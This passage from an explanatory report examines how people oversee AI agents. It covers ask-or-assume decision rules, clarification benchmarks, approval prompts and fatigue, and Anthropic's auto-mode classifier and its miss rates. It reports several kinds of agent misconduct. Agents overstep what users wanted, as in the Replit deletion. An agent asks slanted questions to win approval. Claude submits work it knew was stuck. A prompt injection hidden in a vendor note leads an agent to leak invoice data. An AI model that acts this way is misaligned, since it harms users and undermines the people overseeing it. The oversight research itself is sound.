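where *θ* is the weight of the incoming work and the −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Suppose the incoming work and the human effort matter equally, so *θ* = 0.5. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, as long as people put in no more effort.

In practice people would move their effort to where it is most useful, so the obstacle would be somewhat smaller than in the model. Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends this, with smaller teams and more people on the last steps of a project. The study was also not an experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Not all of the lost gain goes into checking, because people also have to test, polish and decide what is worth releasing. The researchers found more new apps in most of the four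 app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps in the first three months.

### When saved time comes back as checking

How much of the time an agent saves is lost to checking depends mainly on how long checking takes compared with doing the job. When a result is much easier to judge than to produce, the owner keeps most of the time saved. For example, the owner can read a product description in a fraction of the time it takes to write one, and a program needs little human attention if a reliable test can check it.

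In other jobs, the checker has to repeat much of the work. A programmer who reviews a change to an old, complicated system first has to understand the system, which may be most of the effort of writing the change. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised output by about 44% in code projects created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the gain was too small to be statistically reliable. This difference is consistent with old code taking longer to check, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of it.

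The amount of human work an agent adds or saves also depends on who did the job before. If the owner used to write her own descriptions, reading the agent's versions is new work. If an employee wrote them and she already read them, the agent saves the employee's time and leaves hers about the same. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they did not count the time people spend reviewing a professional's work, though such reviews are common. Their figures therefore probably understate the saving for managers who already review other people's work.

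Saved time can also turn into more work of the same kind. For example, an owner who gets her descriptions in an afternoon may decide to have the whole website rewritten. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 workers. AI made them more productive but did not reduce their workload.

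If she can accept a few mistakes, she can read a random sample of ten of her 40 descriptions, which takes 30 minutes instead of two hours. If four of the 40 are bad, the sample will include at least one of them about 70% of the time, and she will then know to read the rest. The other 30% of the time she publishes all four bad ones, but she can replace them as soon as a customer complains.

Sampling works much less well for the profit goal. The agent's decisions over three months vary widely, and a single one, such as a long contract with an unreliable supplier, may matter more than all the others combined. A random sample of ten decisions out of several hundred would probably miss it. The owner could ask the agent for a list of the largest commitments and read only those. That would take less time than a full review, but she would be relying on the agent to pick out the commitments she would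 consider large.

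## When an agent should ask and when it should assume

An owner who reviews the agent's largest commitments at the end of the quarter learns about a bad contract after the agent has signed it. Answering a question beforehand might have taken her four minutes. Questions can make a broad assignment safer without turning it into thirty small ones, because the owner decides only the points where the agent is unsure what she wants.

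In the earlier comparison, thirty bounded tasks took 300 minutes of her time. The profit goal took 120 minutes, plus another 400 if the agent misread her, which averages 320 at a 50% chance of misreading. If the agent asks five questions that take her four minutes each, and her answers cut the chance of a misreading to 20%, her expected time falls to 120 + 20 + 0.2 × 400 = 220 minutes. But fifty questions would take 200 minutes, and even if they removed all risk, she would be back at 320. The agent therefore has to choose which questions to ask.

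### Comparing a guess with a question

To decide, the agent lists the possible readings of an instruction, estimates how likely each is, and compares the expected loss from guessing with the cost of interrupting. Let *p* be the probability that its favoured reading is right, *L* the loss if that reading is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes of the owner's time and answering a question would take her four. If the agent's probability of guessing right is *p* = 0.90, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At *p* = 0.95, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead. The agent should ask when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the time a question takes and *L* is the time a wrong guess wastes.

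| Loss if the guess is wrong | Ask if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.20 |
| 60 minutes | 0.933 |
| 600 minutes | 0.9933 |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.9996 |

An agent rarely has grounds to be 99.96% sure of what someone meant, so for very large losses the rule amounts to always asking.

Asking interrupts the user, delays the work while the agent waits, and reduces the user's trust if the agent asks too much, as Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LHAW*.

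The most likely reading is not always the best one to act on, though the simple form of the rule assumes it is. Suppose the owner writes "clear the slow sellers before Christmas". She probably wants the agent to mark them down, but she may want them removed from the website or returned to the supplier. The table gives invented losses in minutes.

| What the agent does | She meant "mark down" (70%) | She meant "take off the site" (20%) | She meant "return" (10%) | Expected loss |
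|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks them down | 0 | 120 | 120 | 36 |
| Takes them off the site | 15 | 0 | 15 | 12 |
| Returns them | 300 | 300 | 0 | 270 |

If the agent has to guess, it should take the products off the site. That is probably not what she meant, but she can put them back in minutes. Guessing this way would still lose her 12 minutes on average, while a question would take only four, so the agent should ask. If she is in a meeting and an interruption would take 20 minutes of her time, the agent should take the products down for now and tell her.

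### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This kind of calculation is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that scanned a person's email for signs that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It could open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask whether the person wanted that, or do nothing.

Horvitz assigns a value to each combination of what the program does and what the person wants. If *p* is the probability that the person wants help, then

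value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted),

and the value of doing nothing has the same form. Acting becomes the better choice above a threshold *p\**. If *g* is the gain from acting when the person wants help, and *h* is the harm from acting when they do not, setting the two values equal gives *p\** = *h*/(*h* + *g*).

Asking adds a third option, and usually a middle range in which it is best. The following values are invented.

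| | Help wanted | Help unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the program cannot ask, it should act above 57%. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 23%, ask between 23% and 87%, and act above 87%. The ask-or-assume rule covers only the upper boundary because it is based on the premise that the user wants something done. The shop's agent can still do nothing when it considers steps the owner never mentioned, such as changing the returns policy.

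LookOut could also do part of a job. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the person. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. For much the same reason, the shop's agent might hide a product before it returns the stock.

LookOut got its probabilities from a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. A language model can estimate its own uncertainty instead. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate its uncertainty about each request from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the request specifies every detail, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference on at least one point, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent must ask if its score reaches a set threshold. This rule is easy to implement,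 but it leaves out *L*, so the agent asks at the same level of uncertainty whether a mistake would waste five minutes or lose a supplier.

### Where the rule fails

An agent that sees only one reading takes *p* to be 1, so it expects no loss however large *L* is. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, a user asked for a list to be "organized". GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID number in ascending order without asking. Arbital proposes that a system look for several simple concepts that fit its instructions or examples and ask the user which one they meant, instead of adopting the simplest.

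Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. They suggest that agents may notice a detail more easily when it is missing altogether than when it is described vaguely.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the agent puts *p* at 0.97 and the true figure is 0.85, it calculates an expected loss of 1.8 minutes on a 60-minute mistake and does not ask. The real expected loss is nine minutes, more than twice the time lost by asking.

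The agent may also not know how large the loss is. Dropping a product that the owner is proud of can look like a small loss if the agent sees only the sales figures. She can help by telling the agent which kinds of decision matter to her, although she has to think of them first. When a loss could be very large and the agent cannot estimate it, asking is the safer default.

Finally, the rule assumes that the owner's answer reveals what she wants, but the wording of a question can influence the answer. "Shall I switch to the cheaper supplier, or keep losing $400 a month?" encourages her to say yes. "The other supplier would save $400 a month but delivers two days later. Which do you prefer?" lets her weigh the saving against the delay. The agent can also leave out the option she would have chosen. The danger is greater if training has rewarded the agent for finishing its work, because a yes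 lets it carry on. A slanted question can be worse than a guess, because the owner seems to have approved the mistake and has less reason to check for it.

### What happens when researchers withhold information

Researchers test these weaknesses by removing details from complete instructions and observing whether an agent asks for them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 software problems reported on GitHub. A language model shortened each report, removing many of the code snippets and error messages. A second model, which had the full report, played the user.

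When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Asking recovered much of the lost performance, at least with a user who answered at once.

The agents did much worse when they had to notice the gap themselves. In another experiment, the researchers gave them either the full report or the short one and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the short reports, Sonnet 3.5 asked nothing about 81%, and Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing about any of them. A stronger instruction to ask cut Sonnet 4's figure to 18% but made no difference to Qwen. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 missed few gaps but also asked questions about 93% of the complete reports, so encouraging an agent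 to ask can produce more questions without improving its judgement of when to ask.

An agent can also ask better questions if it investigates first. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen about six, but they got similar amounts of information. Sonnet read the code before asking, so it did not ask the user about things it could find out alone.

Pu and colleagues extended this approach to several kinds of longer work. They produced 285 incomplete assignments by removing information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. The table shows results for tasks in which agents use outside software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

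| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores for complete instructions are high partly because the researchers chose tasks that strong models could solve. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt but gained only about as much as the Claude models. On software repairs, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, though it already solved 79% without help.

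The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The extra questions raised its average score for partial progress by 8.9 percentage points. At four minutes a question, they would take the user about 1.9 minutes per attempt. If a complete failure loses the user *L* minutes, and partial progress saves a proportional share of that time, the extra questions save time overall when 0.089*L* exceeds 1.9, or when *L* is more than about 21 minutes. Telling an agent not to ask questions may therefore save the user little time except on the smallest jobs.

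Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to see. They put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. One query was about "quick pit stops" in motor racing but didn't define quick, and another was about schools in northern California but named schools in the south. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only if the question addressed a real gap.

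| Model | Queries solved, full information | Queries solved, with questions | Gaps resolved | Repairs solved, full information | Repairs solved, with questions | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

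These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved by guessing, so one missed gap usually meant failure. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 13% of the time. In ordinary work, an agent can guess many details correctly, or the user can fix a wrong guess afterwards.

The models also failed for different reasons. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs and seldom detected that anything was missing. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A better estimate of *p* would not have helped in those cases, because Claude had already identified its uncertainty.

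Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. These two values alone favour asking a question if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, though the model was also rewarded for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database queries or software repairs also improved its performance on the other.

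Another approach separates finding possible questions from deciding which to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) does this for coding agents, on the grounds that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. With a limit of five questions per task, it struck a better balance between finding gaps and avoiding needless questions than three other methods did on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Better models alone had evidently not solved the problem, though none of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra.

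All of these results except *CONTRA*'s come from simulated users who have the missing information and give it when asked. Real users are slower and less sure of what they want. The simulated person in HiL-Bench gives the same stored answer however the agent words its question, so that test cannot detect whether the wording steers the user's answer.

### When in the task to ask

A question loses value as the agent commits itself. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a bound,

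value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. They tested the idea by supplying that information at fixed points during the work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the proportion of tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
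|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

About three-quarters of the benefit of learning the goal was gone by the 30% mark. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could discover some of it themselves. Some groups of tasks were small, so the exact values are uncertain.

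In a separate set of 300 sessions, agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The ask-or-assume rule can account for when the agent asks. At *p* = 0.90 and *L* = 60, a question asked at the start saves six minutes on average, which justifies a four-minute interruption. If the agent asks later, when an answer can prevent only 40% of the loss, the question saves 2.4 minutes on average and no longer justifies the interruption.

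But an agent cannot ask everything at the start. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database queries when it could explore the database, and only 11% when it had to work from the description alone. The shop's agent should therefore settle the goal with the owner before it begins, and ask about details as they come up. For example, it should ask at the start whether she would accept lower profit this quarter in return for loyal customers.

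### Several agents waiting for one person

The owner may have five agents running, about as many as the earlier fan-out example allowed. A question from one agent can then delay others whose questions are waiting behind it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has one task that lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. The agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or do other parts of the task in the meantime. In each period the person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. An agent that has asked can keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

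The objective is to minimise the expected total cost. Every unfinished task costs *w* per period, and there are charges for each search, each question and each answer. If *r* is the initial probability that the records contain the information, and α is the chance that a single search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *r*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − α)ᵏ).

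With *r* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and then 2%. An agent that has asked, has no other work and finds the person unavailable should search again only if

*q*(*k*)(η + *w*/*a*) > cost of a search,

where η is the cost of an answer and *w*/*a* is the expected cost of waiting for one. If η and *w* are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1, the agent should give up after five failures.

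In the model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking its question sooner rather than later, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one example with a single search, adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent uses a person's time well.

Wang and colleagues' main result is a proof that no score based on each task alone always gives the right order for the person to answer questions. In their example, task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain its answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance that its answer is in the records. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can answer its question.

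| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | If B first | If C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, which is urgent. If C joins the queue, it is better to answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. A's agent can search in the meantime, and its search will probably succeed, leaving the person free for C.

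An exact solution becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues estimate the total cost from pairs of tasks. For each pair, they take the lowest cost when the two tasks share a person and subtract what each would cost with its own person. The difference is the extra cost of sharing. If both tasks can only wait for an answer, it equals min(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*)/*a*, where *wᵢ* and *wⱼ* are the tasks' delay costs and *a* is the fraction of time the person is available. For example, tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 have an extra cost of 2 if the person is available half the time. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that adds up these extra costs came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost, on average. Its cost was between 18% and 31% lower than that of three simple rules, one of which was always to ask.

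They also ran the policy with language-model agents that made purchasing decisions. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with one that ignored the queue. There were only ten groups of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them. There was no saving when the person was always available.

This model does not replace the ask-or-assume rule, because its agents never act on a guess. A rough way to combine the two is to add the other agents' delay to *c*. Suppose a four-minute question holds up two other agents, and the owner loses half a minute for each minute that each of them waits. Then *c* is 4 + 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 8 minutes. An agent with *p* = 0.90 and *L* = 60 has an expected loss of six minutes if it doesn't ask, so it should ask if it is alone but go ahead if asking would hold up the others.

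### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each include a version of this comparison, without numbers, in their published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells a model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. If a request is reasonably clear, the model should usually answer, state its assumptions and offer to adjust. During a long task, when the user may not be watching, it should lean towards making reasonable assumptions, because a needless pause can waste a lot of time. But it should almost always ask before taking a costly or irreversible step.

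In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to respect standards users would not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they already use. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

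The two documents differ most on scope. The *Model Spec* has the user and the model agree on it before autonomous work begins, while the constitution relies more on Claude's judgement during the work. The constitution suggests that Claude reduce the time lost to waiting by asking questions while it continues other work, an approach the model of shared attention also supports, or by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It advises special caution just before a destructive action.

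Making a choice reversible reduces *L*, so fewer questions are worth asking. If the shop's agent keeps a copy of the old product descriptions, it can guess at the owner's preferred tone, because she can restore them in a few minutes if the guess is wrong.

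## Approving actions, plans or results

Clarifying questions help only when the agent notices that it is unsure. If it is confident and wrong, someone else has to catch the mistake. The shop owner can approve each action before the agent takes it, approve a plan before the work starts, or inspect the result.

### What the owner sees at each point

| | Each action | The plan | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
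| What she sees | One command, payment or message | The intended steps in outline | Finished work, perhaps with a log |
| What it costs | A few seconds, possibly hundreds of times | One longer reading before work starts | One inspection, plus any repairs |
| What gets through | A wrong goal pursued in harmless-looking steps | Bad details and departures from the plan | Hidden faults and harm she cannot undo |

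An approval prompt asks a person to permit one action before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, which gives the person very little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

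Prompts also take time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people approved or denied an agent's proposed actions. Those who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds per decision. At that rate, reviewing 300 actions in a quarter would take the shop owner about 80 minutes, not counting the interruptions to her other work.

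Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In Plan Mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lists the steps it intends to take, and the user can edit them before approving. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users sometimes tuned out repeated prompts, and that they most wanted to use their judgement on the overall strategy. Planning also adds work, so Anthropic tells users to skip it when they could describe the change in one sentence.

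A plan can show that the agent has misread the goal before it spends any money. If the owner reads "clear slow-selling lines" in the plan, she can object that one of them is the product she is proud of. But the plan cannot include what the agent hasn't discovered yet. "Ask three suppliers for quotes" sounds harmless, and the owner cannot tell from it that one supplier will answer with a two-year contract.

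Inspecting the result shows the user what the agent produced, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. It also misses faults that are hard to see. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's log of steps missed small errors with large effects. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found it easier to review work afterwards, but they had delegated relatively small tasks.

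Programmers do much of their correcting when they review an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, but interrupted its work in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Accepted changes still introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where agents wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap.

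The owner can also check partway through. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

### How approvals add up to an outcome nobody approved

Suppose the shop's agent asks ten times during the quarter whether it may cut the price of a teapot by 3% to match a competitor. Each request is reasonable, and the owner approves them all. The price is now 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the original, which may be less than the teapot costs her. She would have refused a 26% cut if the agent had asked for it all at once.

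Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes such failures to a mismatch of levels. People authorise a task and software checks individual operations, but the harm lies in the combined outcome. A record might contain "forty-seven green lights" without showing what they led to. The argument is stronger for cases like the teapot, where no single step does the damage, than for the Replit deletion, which Huang also counts as an example. A single prompt before the deletion could have stopped it.

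Approval can also fail when the facts that make an action wrong lie in earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine. An agent that assumed the auditor would want the details could make the same request.

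To detect this, the researchers built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. If the agent writes a file *z* from inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the monitor stores an ancestry *A*(*z*) that includes the ancestry of every input:

*A*(*z*) ⊇ *A*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*zₖ*).

The approval screen then shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The person decides whether that breaks the restriction.

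Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. Twenty people used each screen and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
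| Details, original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The analysis was also not preregistered. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

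Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. An owner whose agent makes one unsafe request in several hundred has far less reason to stay alert.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

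A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. These types included running destructive commands and reading sensitive files. The figure was 61% among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful review of code did not reliably extend to actions.

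Developers who knew of the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, though the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

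Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, concludes that such approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agent that infers from 200 quick approvals that the owner is happy with price cuts could be badly wrong.

Psychologists described this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate industrial plants because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to make sure that the automation works. She cited research finding that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who seldom run the process by hand also lose the skill they need to take over.

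In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A developer who answers approval prompts while writing something else is in much the same position.

Unlike a warning light in a control room, which an operator can overlook, a prompt pauses the work until someone responds. But the agent needs only a click to continue, so the software can record a decision even if the person clicked without making one.

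### How oversight changes with experience

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models.

| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
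| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |
| Interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

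The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so the last row describes unusually ambitious work.

Anthropic explains the first two rows by saying that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch as many mistakes as new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. They may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten.

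While interventions by Anthropic's staff fell, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The models and the product were also changing, and a better agent needs less correction, so this does not show that intervening less often improved the work.

On Anthropic's API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. So people were less involved in the tasks that left the most room for misreading. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million.

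The study also measured how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification, and later accounts sometimes confuse two of its comparisons. Anthropic reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also reports that Claude asked more often than users interrupted, but its text gives no ratio. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), by the software vendor Cosmic, gives values for Anthropic's chart in which Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals and users interrupted in 7.1%. If those values are right, Claude also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, but this comparison applies only to the most complex work.

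Only some of these stops were about what the user meant. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval before acting. When users interrupted, their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

In data from Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted it. The developers studied were early adopters who had opted in to public logging, and Baumann's team may have counted questions differently from Anthropic. For now, only Anthropic's data supports the claim that Claude stops itself more often than people stop it.

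Those data are also limited to one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and the detailed findings on oversight come mostly from one programming tool. Claude classified the complexity of tasks, the reasons for stopping and the degree of human involvement, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying records by hand. In the validation they could do, Claude sometimes labeled tasks as having human involvement when there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds.

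### A classifier in the person's place

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. In auto mode, software allows routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, and sends the rest to a classifier, a second AI model that permits or blocks each one.

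The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's justifications cannot affect its decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it has flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user makes the decisions again.

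To compare this with manual approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

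| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added less than one percentage point to the classifier's rate alone. As the vigilance research would predict, the testers also went from blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

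The experiment probably underestimates how carefully users check actions in their own projects. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose. An owner who sees a command that would delete her customer list has more reason to stop. Anthropic also sells the product it tested, and the comparison did not measure how often either side blocked harmless actions.

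The commands were also "clearly dangerous", but an agent that has misread its user often proposes something that looks sensible. Anthropic's engineering post reports a harder test on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean something up as consent to a destructive step the user never mentioned. The classifier made the same kind of mistake as the agent because it also had to interpret the user's words.

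A stricter classifier would block more harmless work. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of the overreaching actions. The quick first judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of the routine actions but missed only 6.6% of the overreaching ones.

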